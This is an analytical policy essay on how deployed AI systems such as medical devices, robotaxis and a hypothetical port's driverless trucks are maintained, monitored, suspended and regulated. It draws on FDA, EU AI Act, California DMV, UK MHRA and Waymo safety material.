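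The FDA also proposes a voluntary master file, in which a model's supplier would give the agency confidential information about its training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so each maker would still have to prove that its device is safe. Suppliers may choose not to take part. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency as acknowledging a "limited incentive to disclose".

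The most contentious proposal is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports it, arguing that a study before launch measures one version at one time, while monitoring detects failures nobody could have predicted. The consultancy has a commercial interest, since its clients would spend less before they earn revenue. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful that the FDA will go through with it. The agency has offered similar trade-offs for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice. Lenz also notes that current quality rules require new verification when a maker changes the design, but generative AI may drift without any distinct change.

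Monitoring finds errors only after patients have encountered them. Suppose a device has 100,000 conversations a month, and an update causes it to give dangerous advice in one of every 1,000. If monitoring takes a month to detect this, 100 patients will have received the advice. Releasing the update to 2 percent of users first would cut that number to two, but two cases would be harder to notice. Lighter testing before release is therefore easier to defend for a device that suggests questions to ask at an appointment than for one that adjusts insulin doses.

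More than 500 comments gave competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, asked for requirements that increase gradually with risk, warning that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design around those boundaries instead of the risks. It also wanted makers to test specific tasks and identify where a system performs reliably and where it does not, which is close to the case for documented limitations. In an earlier letter, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) accepted that existing rules would need "meaningful adaptation" for generative AI but opposed overly restrictive requirements.

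The FDA has little direct experience with generative AI devices. After the paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the agency had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. Innolitics, however, describes a product from the company UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, that uses a language model for conversation around a fixed medical protocol. The two accounts may use different definitions of a generative AI device. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. Until it does, contracts will probably be the main way to control model updates.

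### Who pays, and what happens when support ends

Deployers and developers each have reason to want the other to pay for maintenance. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, since the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. In an earlier consultation on monitoring, MedTech Dive found that medical groups wanted manufacturers to handle reporting, while device companies opposed new requirements. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that continue to work well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

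A reasonable rule is that whoever makes a change pays for the retesting it causes. If the port replaces its floodlights, the port pays. If the developer releases a new detector, each customer has to repeat a 15-hour acceptance test, or 750 hours across 50 ports. A developer that released a version every month would cause 9,000 hours of testing a year. Having to pay for them would give it a good reason to combine changes into fewer releases. It might also delay urgent fixes, so the contract should exempt them from the rule.

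None of this helps if the developer goes out of business. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) describes such a case. Second Sight, a US company, made retinal implants that gave blind people a limited form of vision, then stopped repairing and upgrading them while more than 350 people still had them. The implants were not learned components, but a hospital or port that depends on one supplier faces the same problem.

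Buyers can ask the developer to deposit the model with a third party, which releases it if the developer fails. A copy of the model is enough to keep the trucks running, but to retrain it, the port would also need the training data, the code and someone who knows how to use them. A group of ports sharing the cost could afford this more easily than one port alone.

Deployers can also be slow to replace an old product even when its developer is still in business. Epic's original sepsis model, for example, was still in wide use three years after its replacement came out. Switching takes time and local testing, and the old model may still work adequately at some sites. An end-of-support date forces a decision that a busy hospital might otherwise postpone.

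Suppose the port's trucks last 12 years and the developer promises updates for seven. The detector does not become unsafe as soon as support ends, and the port can still count misses and restrict the trucks where necessary. But the port will no longer get security fixes and can't retrain the model when another contractor's workers arrive in unfamiliar overalls. It should therefore decide in the sixth year whether to buy a new detector, pay someone else to maintain the old one or plan for a return to human drivers. If it keeps the old detector, the maintenance plan should specify how many misses would require the port to stop using it.

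## Who can refuse, suspend or withdraw permission to operate

The second port's maintenance plan sets the number of misses at which the port must stop using the detector. Suppose the count reaches that number at nine in the evening, while a container ship is loading and the port owes a penalty for every hour the ship leaves late. Somebody has to order 30 trucks to park. Regulators, customers, insurers and courts could also stop the trucks, but none of them has seen the count.

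### Who can stop the trucks tonight

Any worker should be able to stop a truck, but only the safety manager should be able to put the fleet back to work, because a mistaken restart could kill someone, while a needless stop only delays the port. The remote operator can already park a single truck whose camera images arrive late. Parking the whole fleet is harder, because whoever orders it has to justify it to the terminal manager the next morning.

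At 30 misses a month, the port expects 0.03 injuries a month, or one in about 1,000 nights. A safety manager who parks the fleet for a night will therefore almost never be able to show that the stop prevented an injury, and a terminal manager who overrules the stop will look right about 999 times out of 1,000. The port should judge the decision to stop by whether the count of misses had passed the limit in the plan, whatever happened afterwards.

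The safety manager also needs some independence from the people who want the ship loaded. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. It recommended a separate engineering authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs. At the port, the equivalent is a safety manager who reports to the chief executive and has a budget and bonus that the terminal manager doesn't set. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit didn't even have a safety division or a dedicated safety manager.

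Employment law gives limited protection to people who do safety work or raise safety concerns. EU law forbids employers to put designated safety staff at a disadvantage because of their safety work. In the United States, workers who suffer retaliation for raising a safety concern have only 30 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Neither rule gives much protection to a manager whose contract the port doesn't renew, since the manager would have to prove that the decision was retaliation.

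### What outsiders can see and do

| Body | What it can see | What triggers action | How fast it acts | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's safety manager | Logs, video, near misses, propped gates | A number in the maintenance plan | Minutes to a day | Parks the trucks |
| Regulator | Applications, incident reports, whatever its inspectors ask for | A serious incident, a complaint or a false statement | Hours to years | Suspends a permit, orders a recall, fines |
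| Public purchaser | Whatever the contract entitles it to | A missed target or a renewal date | Weeks to years | Refuses to buy, ends the contract |
| Insurer | Claims and its own site surveys | A claim or the annual renewal | Usually months | Raises the premium, adds conditions, refuses cover |
| Court | Internal documents and sworn testimony | A lawsuit, usually after an injury | Usually years, or days for an emergency order | Damages or an order to stop |

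Speed matters most when a fault is severe. If a bad update made the detector miss 10 percent of people, or 1,000 a month, the port's own estimates imply one injury a month. If the remote operator restored the old version within ten minutes, the chance of an injury in that time would be about 1 in 4,300. California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits after a serious crash, and a delay that long at the port would lead to an expected 0.7 injuries. Tesla recalled Autopilot 28 months after NHTSA began investigating it, and a delay that long would lead to an expected 28. Both regulators faced harder questions than whether to undo an update, but an outside body is still unlikely to act as fast as the remote operator.

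Regulators also differ in whether they can stop dangerous work themselves. In Great Britain, a Health and Safety Executive inspector who sees a risk of serious injury can issue a notice that stops the work immediately. In the United States, OSHA, which sets the rules for workplace robots, has to ask a federal court for an order if the employer won't stop voluntarily.

Unlike a regulator, a public purchaser can refuse a product without proving that anything is wrong with it. A White House memorandum of April 2025 uses this power within the federal government by directing agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it afterwards, and stop using it if it doesn't meet the memorandum's minimum practices. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive those practices and is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

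Insurers have long enforced maintenance. In the 19th century, US boiler insurers inspected boilers before covering them. They could do this because boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous. A new kind of detector has no such accident history, so an insurer may exclude it or guess at the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Exclusion puts pressure on the port, which may be unable to run uninsured trucks, but gives it no information about what to fix.

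Courts act last but see the most evidence. The jury in the Key Largo case learned how many times Autopilot had locked McGee out, a number that no regulator had published, but it gave its verdict more than six years after the crash. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon give European courts a more direct way to enforce maintenance. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update or by failure to supply one needed for safety.

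These slower bodies matter at nine in the evening because the safety manager can cite their limits. "The insurer won't cover us above this number" is a much stronger argument than "I think we should stop".

### Duties, dates and fines in the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities.

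The Act doesn't specify how large the risk has to be. Its definition comes from product safety law, which refers to a risk beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the intended purpose. A hospital could debate for weeks whether a fall in an alert's sensitivity from 60 to 45 percent qualifies. A deployer can settle that question in advance by writing a threshold into its maintenance plan.

Developers have to run a monitoring system and correct, withdraw, disable or recall a product that breaks the rules. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone died and two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Medical devices are a partial exception, because existing device law already requires reports of harm to patients. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to actual harm. If a detector's misses triple without hurting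 anyone, the developer may therefore have a duty to suspend it but no duty to report it.

A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a hospital group with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €40 million risks at most €1.2 million. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so some public hospitals may face no fine.

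None of this binds deployers yet. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the obligations for systems on the Act's own high-risk list, such as safety components in electricity and water supply, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They postponed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Even then, Article 26 will not apply directly to the port's trucks, because the amendments left AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation. Workplace safety law already requires the port to protect its dockers.

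Under the transition rules, most systems already on the market before the relevant date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives developers an incentive to keep ageing models exempt by not improving them, which conflicts with the purpose of a maintenance requirement.

### Approval before use, or recall afterwards

In medicine and aviation, developers must show a regulator that their product is safe before it can be used. A device under FDA review has to "demonstrate a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026). In practice, the developers of most AI devices do this by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is an easier test than it sounds. Aircraft manufacturers need the FAA to approve their designs, and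 the agency can ground a whole fleet in a day.

In the US, carmakers don't need safety approval from a regulator before selling a vehicle. They certify their own vehicles against federal standards that set very few requirements for how well an automated system must drive, and NHTSA steps in only when it suspects a defect. This lets good products reach the road quickly, but often the first evidence of a fault is that people have been hurt.

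Missy Cummings, who had worked at NHTSA, wanted agencies to define operating boundaries for AI and issue permits based on them. She wrote in IEEE Spectrum that US transport departments did not have enough people who understood the technology, and proposed better pay, scholarships and placements in university laboratories. Without such people, a permit office would have to rely on the developer's claims for most of what it approved.

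Prior approval can fail too. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX but left much of the detailed work to Boeing's staff. After the first crash, in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other regulators had done so, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

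A growing share of medical AI does not go through approval. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) points out that many decision-support tools, models that hospitals build themselves and generative assistants fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. The agency widened this gap on 6 January 2026 by relaxing its requirements for decision-support tools, as Goodman and Morgan of the University of Maryland describe in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026). A separate federal rule requires suppliers of certified medical record software to disclose basic facts about the predictive tools they include, such as how those tools were developed. The Regulatory Review opposes a plan to drop that rule because these disclosures are one of the few sources of information hospitals have about the unregulated tools.

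### How California withdrew Cruise's permits

California, unlike most of the United States, requires permits for driverless cars. It is also where a regulator has most forcefully used its power to withdraw them.

The state had plenty of warning about Cruise. In June 2022, a Cruise car began a left turn across traffic, wrongly predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, and stopped in its path. The Prius hit it, and passengers in both cars were injured. Cummings also lists Cruise cars that drove through active firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines. In August 2023, a week after the state approved Cruise's round-the-clock paid service in San Francisco, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

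On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise showed the DMV a video of the crash the next day. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and the agency learned about the dragging from another government body. The DMV received the full footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to show all of it, but that a poor internet connection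 had interrupted playback. The firm also found that nobody in the room had mentioned the dragging, which more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. California's utilities commission, NHTSA and federal prosecutors later imposed penalties totalling about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

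The case supports the use of permits, because the DMV acted within 11 days of receiving the footage, and a recall investigation usually takes much longer. But the DMV depended on the company for its evidence, and for ten days it lacked the most important fact about the crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 addresses this problem more directly by making it a crime for a company to withhold safety information when it applies for or holds an authorisation.

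A company in California needs separate DMV permits to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to deploy them. To carry paying passengers, it also needs permission from the utilities commission. Before deployment, it has to state the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself, and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside them. Tesla's Autopilot lacked this kind of interlock. The company needs new approval to widen the domain. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has to pass the notice on to the DMV, which gives the DMV a source of evidence that the company doesn't control.

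### Independent investigation and compulsory upgrades

The National Academies committee called for independent investigation of incidents and for compulsory upgrades to deployed systems when an incident reveals a fault. Aviation does both. Its accident investigators work separately from the regulator and look for causes instead of blame, so people have less reason to hide mistakes. When the FAA turns a finding into an airworthiness directive, nobody may fly an affected aircraft until it complies with the directive.

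Driverless cars have only part of the aviation model. The NTSB investigates very few road crashes, and carmakers can leave its recommendations unanswered, as Tesla did after the 2016 crash. The most detailed account of Cruise's conduct came from lawyers Cruise paid. Britain's new law creates automated-vehicle inspectors to find out how to prevent harm, and the results may show whether the aviation model works on roads.

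At the port, an independent investigator would be most useful for comparing sites. If a truck hits a lasher carrying a steel rod, the port can ban rods from its lanes, but 49 others may use the same detector. An investigator could alert them all, and a regulator could then require the developer to fix the fault everywhere.

Compulsory upgrades can introduce new faults, a risk that the committee's aviation example does not show. A new bracket on an aircraft wing rarely weakens another part, but the detector update that fixed the problem with green overalls made the trucks worse at detecting lashers with rods. If a regulator had ordered every port to install it, the new fault could have spread to ports that never had the old one. An order should therefore require each deployer to remove the hazard by a set date, but let the deployer choose between the update and another measure, such as closing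 a lane.

### The UK commission's plan

Britain is trying to move medical AI from a single approval to continuing supervision. In September 2025, its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The commission heard from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Under the best-known proposal, a new model would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation if it performed well in use. The MHRA's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display.

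To support that supervision, the regulator should be able to identify each device in use and its version, according to *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026). Under the plan, manufacturers would report on performance more regularly, and the MHRA could fine those that break the law. The public could look up safety information about a particular device, including any adverse incidents.

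The commission also found that many AI products enter the market as Class I devices, the lowest risk category, on the manufacturer's own declaration. It suggested that some may need more oversight before they are used. However, it considered the rules for updates too restrictive. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes it as saying that models need ongoing upkeep and that the current framework "does not enable this best practice easily".

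The commission would give hospitals, professionals and regulators distinct safety duties rather than hold the manufacturer solely responsible. Contracts would state which risk controls the manufacturer and the hospital had each agreed to provide. HTN reports that the commission wanted to avoid leaving frontline staff "carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". In November, the American Medical Association similarly assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health care organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

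When several parties share responsibility, each can easily leave it to the others. If a sepsis alert fails because a laboratory changed its test kit, the manufacturer may blame the hospital's data and the hospital may blame the model, while the doctor will have to face the family. The commission's emphasis on contracts is the best answer, provided that one party is responsible for each duty. The commission also recommended that health bodies make sure patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

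The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. So far, acceptance mostly means further work. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA will start testing ways to monitor devices after deployment and has promised draft guidance by the end of December on changes to devices. The MHRA will consult next year on how to classify devices. The government has committed only to "exploring" staged authorisation.

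It is uncertain whether hospitals can do their share. The commission proposes a toolbox to help them assess their readiness. Jennifer Dixon runs the Health Foundation, the charity that supplied much of the commission's research. She said the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the necessary scale. Staged authorisation could widen the differences between hospitals, because the first stages would go to those that can already demonstrate readiness.

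### Models that academic hospitals build themselves

A hospital that builds a model for its own patients is both developer and deployer, which fits badly with rules written for companies that sell devices. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate regulatory framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb wants these models to be regulated, but not as commercial devices. The three experts RAPS consulted supported the plan.

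There is a good case for treating these hospitals differently. They have the training data, the patients' outcomes and the staff who wrote the code, so they can find and correct a fault without waiting for a supplier. A full FDA application could also cost more than the model itself, which one hospital will use and may revise every few months.

When a hospital builds its own model, staff have no outside seller to be suspicious of, and a colleague needs more courage to switch off a model built by the head of cardiology. A separate regime for these models would therefore need to require somebody independent, perhaps a reviewer from another academic hospital with the power to suspend use. It would also need rules for when the hospital shares the model with a small affiliate, where the patients are different and nobody can retrain it. The model is then close to being a product, and the ordinary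 rules make more sense.

### The argument from delay

Every condition in this process takes time, and the delay leads to more deaths if the automated system is already safer than what it replaces. Robotaxis provide the strongest evidence of such a safety gain. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They estimated that the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures, covering 127 million miles to September 2025, show about 90 percent fewer serious crashes.

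About 39,000 people die on US roads each year. If self-driving cars with half the usual death rate drove 1 percent of all miles, roughly 195 fewer people would die annually, so each six months of delay would mean nearly 100 more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled the effects of releasing such cars earlier or later over several decades. They found that releasing them when they are only 10 percent safer than human drivers saves more lives in most scenarios than waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

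Critics of medical regulation make a similar argument. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* contend that developers remove useful features, such as urgent alerts and specific risk percentages, so that the FDA won't classify their software as a device, which leaves doctors with weaker tools. Dreyer and Hillis, two doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, complain in *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) that the agency promised a modern framework and then defended the old one. Rules may also favour large companies. The law firm ArentFox Schiff argues in *Beyond the Algorithm* that continuing regulation leads hospitals to prefer suppliers already equipped for it, which speeds up consolidation.

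The robotaxi figures are impressive and deserve to be taken seriously even though Waymo's employees did the analysis, because they published their method and took the crash data from reports that federal rules require. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found similar results over 25.3 million miles, with 88 percent fewer liability claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than human drivers. The advantage was almost as large against recent car models with modern safety equipment, so it does not come only from comparing new cars with old ones.

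Still, the comparisons support weaker conclusions than advocates sometimes want. Most of the miles were on city streets in places with little snow, so they are weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter. They also cover only one company's cars, so they were not evidence that Cruise's cars were safe. Deaths are too rare so far to compare with confidence. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it matches the human death rate at the time, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the rule of three.

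Good average safety figures can hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 cases, some of them after Waymo's first fix. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road near schools at the start and end of the day, and Waymo declined. The district couldn't order it to do so because Texas law doesn't let local governments regulate automated vehicles. This restriction would have reduced the overall safety benefit very little.

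### Replies, and permission in stages

The best reply to the argument from delay is that somebody has to know the system is safer. Waymo can make its case partly because regulators made it report crashes and state where its cars drive. For many medical tools, nobody has comparable evidence. *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the industry group Coalition for Health AI, thinks the main obstacle to adoption is the lack of proof that the tools work, not policy. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (ai@cam, University of Cambridge, 2026) goes further and calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, because much innovation depends on institutions that people trust. Cruise's collapse fits that view, though one company's failure is weak evidence for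 it.

How much delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly someone can stop a bad system. Suppose a third port considers the trucks. Its human drivers injure one person in 50 months, while the trucks, if they perform as documented, will injure one in 100. Waiting six months for an outside review then costs 0.06 injuries. But suppose there is some chance *q* that the trucks are much worse in this yard and will injure one person every five months, which is 0.18 a month more than the human drivers do. If *h* is the extra harm before someone stops them, and the review would always catch the problem, the review is worthwhile when:

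*q* × *h* > (1 − *q*) × 0.06

If the port's own monitoring stops bad trucks after one month, *h* is 0.18, and the review is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds 25 percent. If nobody stops them until a regulator acts two years later, *h* is 4.32, and a *q* of 1.4 percent is enough. A deployer therefore has a fair claim to a shorter review if it can show that it will notice a fault and act on it, but not otherwise.

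Staged permission reduces both the harm from holding back good trucks and the harm from allowing bad ones. If the third port runs only two of its 30 trucks for a month and the trucks are good, it prevents only about 0.009 fewer injuries than if it ran all 30. If the trucks are bad, the two cause 0.012 extra injuries, and the port will find out, because they meet about 670 people a month and would fail to detect about 13 of them. Good trucks would fail to detect fewer than one. As with the staged release of an update, a trial this small would not reliably reveal a lesser fault.

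Several governments already grant permission in stages. California's permits progress from operation with a safety driver to paid driverless service. The National Academies point to "sandboxes" in Singapore and the EU, where developers test AI under a regulator's supervision before wider release, and Hughes reports that US states are now moving quickly to set them up for health care. The value of these schemes depends on their rules for moving between stages, because a sandbox that every product eventually leaves only delays approval.

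The rules should set numerical thresholds for both expanding and reducing operation. The third port might go from two trucks to ten after a month with no unexplained miss, and to all 30 after reviewers have checked 5,000 encounters and found fewer than ten misses. If a later month reaches ten misses, the port goes back to ten trucks until staff know why. Going back a stage is easier to order at nine in the evening than a full shutdown, because a third of the fleet can still load the ship.
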